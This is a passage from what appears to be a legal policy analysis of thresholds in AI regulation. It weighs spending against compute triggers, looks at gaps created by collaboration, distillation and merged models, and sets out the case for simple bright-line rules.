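A trigger based only on spending would cover a company that spends $1 billion on thousands of harmless models for translation or advertising, but miss a small company that cheaply builds something dangerous from an open model. It would also do little to stop a partnership between two independent companies that each spend $600 million. The most useful design would probably apply basic duties, such as having a safety framework and reporting incidents, to companies that meet either the spending or the compute trigger, and keep model-specific duties for models above the compute threshold or designated by the regulator.

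### The case for a bright line

Many lawyers would object to adding any of this. An engineer can check whether a training run crosses a simple threshold, but each new paragraph about partners, teachers and objective reasons makes the answer depend more on legal advice. Large companies can afford that advice, but a university group that wants to merge published models may give up.

A 1.19T model is also not much more dangerous than a 0.99T model, which the law leaves unregulated without controversy. Letting a few models escape the rule because two companies shared the work may do less harm than investigating every collaboration. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it let Emerson sell its shares in two steps.

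A legislature that still worries about the gap can lower its threshold. If the EU went from T to 0.75T, no single modification within the one-third limit could take a model past T without someone having to notify. The rule would stay just as simple, but every honest developer with a model between 0.75T and T would also have to comply.

That remedy becomes less practical for larger gaps. If California counts only each company's own compute, two companies can together reach 2T, and the state would have to halve its threshold to compensate. No single reduction would work for distillation, because an unreleased teacher can be any size. Lowering the threshold also would not resolve the uncertainty over merged models, since developers would still not know which operations to count toward it.

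The argument for bright lines is therefore strongest against paragraph 3, which gives the regulator discretion. It is weakest against paragraph 1, because "Count every operation behind the weights" is itself a bright line, and a clearer one than California has now. Counting teachers is harder to defend as simple, because the rule would have to define a teacher and include a safe harbour for small students. A legislature that wanted the simplest workable rule could count reused weights in full, make the company that completes the model responsible, and cover unusually capable students by designation.
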